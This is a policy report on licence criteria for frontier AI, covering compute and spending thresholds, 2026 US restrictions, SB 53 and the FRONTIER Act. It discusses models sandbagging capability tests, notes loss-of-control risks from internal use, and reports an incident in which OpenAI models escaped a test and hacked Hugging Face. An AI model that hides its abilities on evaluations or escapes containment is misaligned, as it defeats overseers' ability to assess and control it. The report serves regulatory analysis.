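# Licensing criteria for frontier AI that do not depend on validated capability tests

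## What a licence for frontier AI is, and why it may not rest on capability tests

A licence for frontier AI is official permission that a company must get before it can legally build, use or release one of the most capable AI models. Governments license airlines and medicines in the same way. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses "frontier AI" for highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The word "could" means that the definition includes models whose dangers nobody has yet confirmed, and a regulator still needs grounds for approving or refusing them.

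Capability tests, which measure what a model can do, are the obvious basis for licensing frontier AI. Several people who build or study these tests doubt that they are enough on their own to decide whether to grant a licence, so this report looks at other conditions.

### Permission, registration, disclosure and liability

Registration requires a developer to tell the government who it is and what it is building, but gives officials no power to refuse. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create a public registry of this kind and require companies to disclose their ultimate owners, at least to the Commerce Department. Disclosure rules require a developer to publish or hand over documents such as its safety framework, which describes how it assesses and limits severe risks.

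Liability leaves the developer free to act but makes it pay if harm follows. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under liability, officials do not have to predict anything, because a court looks at what happened. The problem is the size of the harms in question, since a company that helped to cause an epidemic could not pay for the damage.

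A licence can stop harm before it happens, but officials then need a reason to act before any harm has occurred, and they delay harmless models along with dangerous ones. Licence conditions are the requirements a developer must meet to get permission. A government can use all four instruments together. Anderljung and colleagues wanted registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing. They treated licensing as one possible way to enforce safety standards, alongside a supervisor with power to punish breaches.

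### Licensing a developer, a training run or a release

A government can license the company itself. Officials can then examine who runs it, how much money it has, what has gone wrong there before, and how well it protects its model weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. These checks do not tell officials anything about models that do not yet exist.

Regulators can also license each large training run. Before training starts, a developer can state how much compute it plans to use, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations, or floating-point operations (FLOP). It can only forecast what the finished model will be able to do, and that forecast is unreliable. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, pointed out that such forecasts rely on "precursor" abilities, weaker skills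 that should appear in earlier models before the dangerous ones emerge. Nobody can guarantee that the precursors will appear first, or early enough for people to act.

Officials can instead license a model's release. They know more at this stage than at any earlier one because the model exists and they can test it. But the developer may already be using the model in-house, and thieves may already have the weights. Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of AI catastrophe, argued that training and internal use could themselves lead to loss of control if the model had harmful aims. The draft SAFE AI Act would partly address this by having government evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release.

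### What it would take to validate a test

A test is validated once someone has shown that its results predict the outcome it is used to judge. Researchers could validate a driving test by checking whether drivers who barely passed later crash more often than drivers who passed easily. Validating a capability test for frontier models in the same way would require a defined harm, scores for many models, and a record of what each model went on to do.

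That record is hard to obtain because the worst outcomes are rare, and if officials block every model that fails, they never learn which of those models would have been harmless. Researchers have not yet finished even the more modest task of showing that scores predict performance on realistic work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* by observing that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores remained unclear. Their employer METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, still listed the relation between scores and real-world capabilities as work to be done in its *November 2025 progress report*.

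Kwa and colleagues proposed the time horizon, a now-famous measure of the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. A year and a half later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that progress stayed exponential on some capabilities, while models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A regulator who wanted to base a licence on one number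 would have to decide which of these results to count.

The cost of testing makes this worse. METR needs human experts to do each task first to measure how long it takes them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 specialist hours and cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. As models improve, evaluators need even longer tasks.

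Better access would help, but only to a limited extent. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators looked inside Anthropic, a leading American developer, to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A licensing authority could presumably demand to see everything, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and forcing a developer to disclose such evidence would not settle which interpretation was right.

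### Scores that move with the budget

Test results also depend on how much computing the model may use while it works. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the same models with increasingly large budgets of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. For narrow hacking tasks, it estimated the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of success. For the best models, that length rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. About 8% of the tasks in the suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

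Suppose a statute barred the release of any model that could do eight hours of expert hacking work. The best models could be released if they were tested at the smaller budget, but not if they were tested at the larger one. The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

The software around a model has a similar effect. Barnett and Thiergart recount how GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of one class of software flaws in an initial benchmark. After other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

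The budget problem looks like the easiest of these to fix. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to establish how large a budget must be before raising it further no longer helps a model complete harder tasks. On a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. But a score that is still climbing when the budget runs out is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

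More computing power does not help when a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators can try to draw out a dangerous skill by retraining the model on examples of it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where humans can supply the examples, such as known security flaws, but argue that it fails for attacks no human has thought of. Their argument concerns what evaluators cannot rule out and includes no estimate of how often models sandbag. Still, a licensing official who has only a low score to go on cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or is hiding it.

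### What tests can still show

If a model breaks into a system during a test, Barnett and Thiergart treat that as conclusive evidence that it has at least that much capability. They think officials can in principle also use tests to learn whether people could misuse a current model, provided the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding its dangerous uses. Evaluators can gain this advantage by working with versions that have had no safety training. They lose it if attackers steal the model's weights, so this use of tests depends on good security.

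Scores can also rank models. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a higher score is decent evidence of a better model but does not show how much better, since a small difference in score could reflect a very large difference in ability or almost none. Scores are therefore enough to pick out the strongest models for scrutiny, but they are a poor basis for a pass mark.

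A dangerous test result therefore gives a regulator good reason to refuse a licence or attach conditions, while a reassuring one gives only weak reason to grant a licence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal still proposed that developers above a compute threshold submit their models for government testing before sale, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported.

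### Conditions of other kinds

Licence conditions can concern what goes into a model or a company (input criteria), how the developer works (process criteria), or measured results (outcome criteria). Capability tests and counts of real accidents are both outcome criteria. Without capability tests, a drafter can still consider six kinds of condition.

| Condition | Kind | What a regulator would check |
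|---|---|---|
| Size, by training compute or a substitute such as spending | Mostly input | Hardware records, cloud bills, accounts |
| Security for model weights | Process | Which attackers the defences can stop |
| Fitness and track record | Input and outcome | Competence, honesty, resources, past conduct |
| Incident detection and reporting | Process | Monitoring, drills, earlier reports |
| Safety staff | Process | Numbers, skills and authority |
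| A documented risk process | Process | The safety framework, and whether staff follow it |

Size usually determines who needs a licence, but not who should get one. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, called compute "a screen, not a definition of risk".

### The American restrictions of 2026

The United States acquired something close to a licensing system in the summer of 2026 without passing a law. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework, under which developers would give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release. The order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable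 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy.

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out this sequence. The think tank, a critic of the president, allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to the use of power without rules: officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

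Developers could not look up what would get their models restricted or cleared. In a bipartisan letter published by Representative Liccardo's office, House members asked the Commerce Department for its criteria for restoring access. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, five Democratic senators asked which officials were deciding and under what legal authority. De Mooy accepted the case for security review before release and asked for the procedure that normally comes with it: published thresholds, a deadline after which release goes ahead by default, written reasons and an appeal.

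Congress could supply that by statute. On 3 December 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, outside bodies that the government licenses to assess developers, would be central to the evaluations. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing regime that in effect formalises what the administration already does.

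### The charge of arbitrariness

If capability tests are not yet reliable enough to support licensing decisions, a critic can say that any such decision is arbitrary. This objection takes three forms, and a licence condition may be open to only one of them.

One complaint is that the line is arbitrary because nothing justifies a given cut-off over another nearby. De Mooy notes that an earlier US federal threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP and that the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall below the US threshold and above the EU one, though it would be equally dangerous in both places.

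A condition may also have a *weak link to harm*, meaning nobody has shown that meeting it makes anyone safer. In December 2026 six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise just by signing a contract. If the same promise became a licence condition, a critic could fairly ask how signing a contract prevents accidents.

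The last complaint is *unguided discretion*, which means officials could treat similar cases differently without breaking any rule. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with approved access under the federal arrangements in August, with no published eligibility criteria. If two hospitals had the same security and the same need, an official could admit one and reject the other, and the rejected hospital would have no rule to cite in an appeal.

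## Setting a training-compute threshold

A training-compute threshold leaves officials little discretion. Two officials with the same training records should calculate roughly the same total number of operations and therefore treat the model the same way. This helps explain why lawmakers in the EU and California, and a US president, all chose one. But developers can count operations in several ways, and a statute that specifies only the threshold number lets them choose the method.

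### Counting the operations

Nearly all the arithmetic in training a language model involves its parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which costs about four operations more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

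C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues popularised this approximation in a 2020 study of how language models improve with scale.

Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This model is above the European Union's line of 10²⁵ and below the line of 10²⁶ in SB 53, California's law on frontier models.

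The word "active" matters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. Suppose the model had a trillion parameters in total but used 200 billion of them for any one token. The correct count would still be 2.4 × 10²⁵, but using the total would give 1.2 × 10²⁶ and wrongly place the model over California's threshold. The formula also leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another, so it undercounts somewhat when a model trains on very long texts.

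A regulator can check the result using hardware data by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of top speed would finish training the example model in about 70 days. If the cloud bills show 200 days, the developer needs to explain the difference.

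This check depends on the precision of the numbers used in training. A chip does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a regulator who wrongly assumes 16-bit training will calculate about half the true count. The developer should therefore report the number format along with the total.

### Deciding which training counts

When lawmakers picked their thresholds, pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, used almost all of a model's training compute. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. Generating each attempt takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token, and learning from it takes about six more. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and 3 ×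 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ only if both count.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) doubted that the EU threshold would capture models that owe their strength to training after pretraining, unless the phrase "cumulative compute used for training" was interpreted quite broadly. The interpretation needed seems less broad than that, because a recital of the AI Act includes activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. SB 53 explicitly lists reinforcement learning.

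Caputo's broader concern, that models now gain ability from compute used at inference, is harder to answer. AISI measured a jump in performance when it gave the same models more tokens to work with, and a count of training operations would not reflect that jump.

Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. Generating each token takes about two operations per active parameter of the generating model. If a statute ignores this compute, a developer can shift compute out of the count by using a large model to generate training data. But counting all such compute would make developers who download public synthetic data account for operations that others performed. A sensible compromise is to count only the compute used for data that the developer generated or commissioned.

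The threshold also needs a rule for failed training runs. A developer may use 10²⁵ FLOP on a run that goes wrong, discard the result and start again. Only the engineers' experience carries over to the final model, so counting the failed run would make a less skilled developer look more dangerous than a skilled one. But a developer might call a run a failure and secretly keep part of it for the final model. The statute could count any run whose weights or outputs went into the final model, and require the developer to log the others.

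### Later training, splitting and distillation

Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the example model, that means more than 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company cannot find out the original figure and the Act treats the original model as a systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold instead.

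Two California bills treat compute added after the original training run differently. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning passed a separate compute threshold and cost over $10 million. SB 53 adds the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to that of the original run. Under SB 53, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, released, and then trained with another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cross the threshold.

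A cumulative count could also classify a small firm that lightly adjusts a huge open model as a frontier developer. SB 53 avoids this by counting only the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. But if one company performs the first 9 × 10²⁵ operations and a second adds 2 × 10²⁵, neither passes the 10²⁶ threshold, even though the model's total does. The European rule has a similar weakness. Three firms in turn could each add 30% to the compute of the model they received, more than doubling the total without any of them exceeding the rule's one-third limit.

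Toner and Fist, who summarised workshops run by two Washington think tanks, CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), expected this behaviour and compared it to the evasion of American bank reporting rules. Banks must report transactions above $10,000, so people who want to avoid scrutiny break large payments into smaller ones. The comparison also suggests a remedy, which is to add together the compute of companies that act in concert.

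Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's skill. Suppose the teacher is the example model and the student has 20 billion parameters and is trained on 2 trillion tokens that the teacher generated. Training the student takes 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and generating those tokens takes 8 × 10²³. The total is about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, even with the synthetic data counted.

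Only a rule that adds the teacher's training compute to the student's, or that names distillation directly, would cover this student. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took the second approach and covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. Such a rule works best when one company owns both models. A developer that copies a rival's model by collecting its answers does not know how much compute was used to train the teacher, and has a strong incentive to deny using one.

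### Who reports, and how a regulator checks

The developer has to report the training compute because nobody else sees the whole process. Under the AI Act, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Toner and Fist suggested that developers also report the number of parameters and key facts about the training data, so that an official could redo the 6ND calculation.

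Cloud companies can supply a second set of figures. Toner and Fist proposed that these companies identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute and require them to state how they plan to use it. This helps less when a developer owns its data centres. Toner and Fist also warned that burdensome requirements on large clusters could push developers towards scattered or older chips, which are harder to monitor.

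A more thorough method is for each company to log all its computing work in a database, as Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The database would record each job's chip-hours, chip type, purpose and model, among other details. They designed it to verify a slowdown in AI research, but an auditor could also add up the entries for one model and compare the sum with the developer's declaration. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not be reliable against companies with a strong reason to cheat, and argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If a single model's total were that accurate, an auditor could easily tell which side of the threshold the example model was on, but could not do so for a model at 9.8 × 10²⁵.

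Auditors could also work inside the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor, among other things, how Anthropic allocates its compute.

Counting training compute takes a developer little extra work, since any company that spends heavily on a training run has already budgeted the compute. Disclosing the total is a greater burden, because leading developers usually hide it from competitors, who could use it to infer how efficient their methods are. Confidential filing removes most of this burden, but then outsiders cannot check whether the regulator applies the threshold consistently.

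### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

The higher figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order also covered data centres able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which could in theory reach 10²⁶ in under twelve days. It did not explain why it used these numbers. According to Caputo, they were meant to serve only until the Commerce Department wrote its own definitions. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. By then the Biden administration had also used the 10²⁶ figure in its rules on exporting AI technology, and California later put it into SB 53.

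The EU settled on 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. The Commission said this captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more compute than this is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models on other grounds. Caputo still expected most classifications to depend on the compute threshold, because it is the Act's only sharp cut-off.

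The EU set its threshold just below the training compute of the best 2023 models, and the US set its threshold just above it. Both justified their choice by which models existed that year, and neither identified an amount of compute at which models become dangerous. The Commission's explanation would have justified 1.5 × 10²⁵ about equally well. The arbitrary-line objection clearly applies here, though the gap between the two figures also reflects a real difference in aim. The EU wanted duties for models already on the market, while the US wanted early notice of the next generation.

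### How many models each line will catch

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows as computing power gets cheaper and developers buy more of it. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and two with more than 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how these numbers will rise.

The projection starts with the world's total AI compute. Historical training data suggested that this compute would grow 6.3 times a year, while a more detailed forecast by Romeo Dean suggested 3.4 times. The projection gives Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical one, which produces a growth rate of 4.1 times a year. It then assumes that 40% of the compute will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

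Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest had consistently accounted for around 90% of the year's training compute. Because the size of the largest model was uncertain, they let its share range from 5% to 50%. They drew models at random until the compute ran out, and repeated the simulation a thousand times. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

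| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every historical count fell inside their intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, which seems too strong because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, so the test partly reused the same data. They left 2024 out of the fit, and the median forecast for that year was 23 models, compared with 24 on record, but they had supplied the true size of the year's largest model.

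The number of licence applications could also differ from these figures. Some of the models will never be offered in Europe or America, which would reduce the caseload, while companies that modify existing models could increase it. The database includes only notable models, so it omits some ordinary ones, and it omits more as a threshold falls further behind the frontier. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own projections and concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

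There is also an error in the other direction, discovered only in December 2026. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so a database like Epoch's depends heavily on outside estimates, and those estimates had been too high for at least one leading developer.

### Frontier models below the line

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many used considerably less. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan also wrote that public estimates had typically overstated the models' compute, and that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do.

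The totals include training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. backslashN (2026) relayed this clarification from McCandlish in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A more careful definition of training compute would therefore not have brought these models over California's threshold.

In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10²⁶ operations and that several models in its Opus line did not. If he is right, SB 53 covers Anthropic as a company because it has trained at least one frontier model, but duties that attach to each frontier model would not apply to its models below that threshold.

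McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone may miss capable models, and that reliance on it had already left one serious incident outside the law, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In that incident, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that California's SB 53 did not cover the hack. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it in August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

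California's lawmakers made SB 53 depend more heavily on compute as they amended it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, in part by excluding models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation.

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10²⁶ a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it cannot see their figures. That makes the proposal more credible than a request for rules that would mainly affect competitors. It also means Claude may be an unusual case, and other companies' best models may still be above 10²⁶.

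### How fast a fixed line decays

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a level of ability that takes C₀ training operations to reach today will take C₀ / gᵗ operations after t years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated g at about six in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed many models and benchmarks on a common scale so they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. The compute needed would drop below the EU threshold after roughly fifteen months.

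Other figures imply a slower decline. CNAS, one of the think tanks behind the workshops, once projected that the cost of training a model of given ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold a year. Part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware, which does not reduce the number of operations. Estimates based on benchmarks can also overstate the decline, because newer models may have trained on material that resembles the tests.

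A single yearly factor may be too simple. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A gain measured at the frontier may therefore shrink when a smaller developer tries to get the same ability from a much smaller run. The figure of 2.8 × 10²⁴ is best treated as an estimate that assumes sixfold gains hold at every scale down to that size.

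Nesov's reply gives an example closer to the present. If Anthropic used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train Fable 5.0, and newer methods are about three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with 10²⁶. Both inputs are guesses, but if they are right, an equally capable model could fall outside California's SB 53, which covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, even though Fable 5.0 was well over that threshold. Smaller runs are also easier to hide, and backslashN worried about what this means for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters.

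As developers acquire more compute, a fixed training-compute threshold covers a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier. It also misses models as capable as those it used to cover, because better algorithms let developers train them with less compute. Raising the threshold reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

### Compute as a first screen

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) proposes that regulators use compute to find general-purpose models that might be risky. Like most careful advocates of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler did not intend them to determine whether a model is safe. The developer would notify the regulator, and evaluations and risk assessments would then help determine which safeguards the model needed. Heim and Koessler also expected regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

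A training-compute threshold is practical partly because a regulator can apply it before training starts, when forecasts of the model's abilities are still unreliable. Among models of a similar type, more compute generally brings more ability. Toner and Fist add that a high threshold spares small developers, because they cannot afford the largest training runs, some of which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold faces some paperwork and perhaps an inspection, provided that officials treat crossing it as grounds for review rather than refusal.

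The reply is that a screen's misses are much worse than its false alarms. Extra scrutiny of a harmless model shows the regulator that it is harmless, but if a dangerous model stays below the threshold, nobody in government examines it and none of the later safeguards apply. Kaplan's disclosure indicates that frontier models in 2026 fall below at least the 10²⁶ threshold, so a screen set there is failing at the one job its defenders gave it.

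Anthropic proposes lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, the lower threshold would have covered 77 models by the end of 2026 instead of 24, about tripling the regulator's work. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the change offsets about fifteen months of progress, after which developers can achieve with 10²⁵ operations what used to take 10²⁶. It may still be worthwhile if the duties at this first stage are light.

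Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, a number that a regulator could plan for. Toner and Fist distinguish models at the cutting edge from models above some level of risk, and a moving threshold suits a licence meant for the first group. If the concern is that a model can help someone build a weapon, that ability stays just as dangerous after the frontier advances, but a rising threshold will exempt such models as they become cheaper to make. An unusually efficient developer could also build one of the best models in the world with less than a tenth of the compute used in the largest run.

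The remaining option is to give regulators more than one way to decide which models are covered. Toner and Fist describe two designs, a narrow compute threshold with additional criteria that bring in other models, and a broad threshold with exemptions for developers who show that they do not need supervision. The AI Act follows the first design, since the Commission can designate a model that falls below 10²⁵ FLOP. California may be moving towards the second. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow (summarised in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

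Adding criteria or exemptions to a compute threshold reintroduces some of the judgement that the threshold was supposed to remove. An official has to decide which smaller models deserve attention or which developers to excuse. A licensing statute that keeps 10²⁶ as its only criterion avoids those decisions, but according to Anthropic's figures, it would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026.

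## Setting thresholds by spending, training loss or use of compute

The Claude models that fell below 10²⁶ FLOP came from one of the world's largest AI companies. A statute that applied to the company itself would have covered all of them, however little compute each had used. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed regulating frontier AI this way in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank.

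### Covering the company instead of the model

In Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, the law applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A legislature could choose another amount, or count only spending on compute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a threshold based on a company's spending to one based on compute, partly because a leading company spends heavily whichever technique it uses to improve its models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly used too little compute to meet the threshold in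 California's SB 1047, but a rule based on OpenAI's budget would have covered it.

Some dangers have little to do with any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a new training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also own one model that works well as an independent agent but lacks knowledge of biological weapons, and a weaker model that has that knowledge, which could be fairly safe separately but dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a procedural failure can suddenly make a safe product risky, so American law supervises the bank as a whole. Drugs, by contrast, can be approved one at a time because what a maker does after shipping a drug rarely makes it more dangerous.

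They also rejected a statute that would take effect only when a model showed a dangerous property, because it would reward developers for not looking for such properties.

A spending threshold could miss a dangerous model built by a small laboratory. If training costs fell fourfold each year, as CNAS once projected, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $60 million in two years. A company could then match today's best models while staying far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan are mainly concerned with new kinds of risk, which the biggest spenders will probably encounter first, and they do not want company-based rules to be the only ones. Their answer is reasonable for a law meant to find out what the dangers are, but a licence meant to keep a known weapon-building ability out of unlicensed hands also needs a trigger based on the model.

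### Measuring what a developer spends

A regulator can check spending against audited accounts, cloud bills and payroll, which takes much less technical skill than checking a count of operations. Most companies already keep these records, so the extra cost is small. The hard part is deciding which spending counts.

Suppose a company pays $1.6 billion for a data centre that both trains models and serves customers. If it attributes 55% of the cost to development, its development spending is $880 million, which is below a $1 billion threshold, but if it attributes 65%, the figure is $1.04 billion, which is above it. The statute should therefore specify how to divide the cost, for instance by chip-hours, and require the developer to use the same method every year.

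A developer might also give shares to an investor that owns data centres in exchange for computing, then argue that it spent nothing. Valuing such deals at market price would prevent this. Developers could also stay below the threshold by dividing their research among several subsidiaries that each spend $900 million, so a spending rule has to add up the spending of affiliated companies.

### The tiers of the FRONTIER Act

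The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, combines a compute threshold with tests of company size. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It is a "large" frontier developer if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenues and $10 billion in spending. Hashim and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so these figures may be out of date.

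According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, all frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report whenever they deploy a new frontier model. Large developers would also have to register, publish a safety framework, undergo an annual audit and report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation.

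California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their upper tier by revenue alone, at more than $500 million a year. The federal revenue figure is much lower, at $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, but it comes with the spending test. The table applies the July text and SB 53 to three invented developers.

| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | Development spending over 36 months | Largest model (FLOP) | FRONTIER Act, July text | SB 53 |
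|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | None | $3 billion | 2 × 10²⁶ | Lowest tier | Lowest tier |
| Birch | $1.2 billion ($400 million a year) | $4 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ | Large | Lowest tier |
| Cedar | $12 billion | $25 billion | 8 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Not covered |

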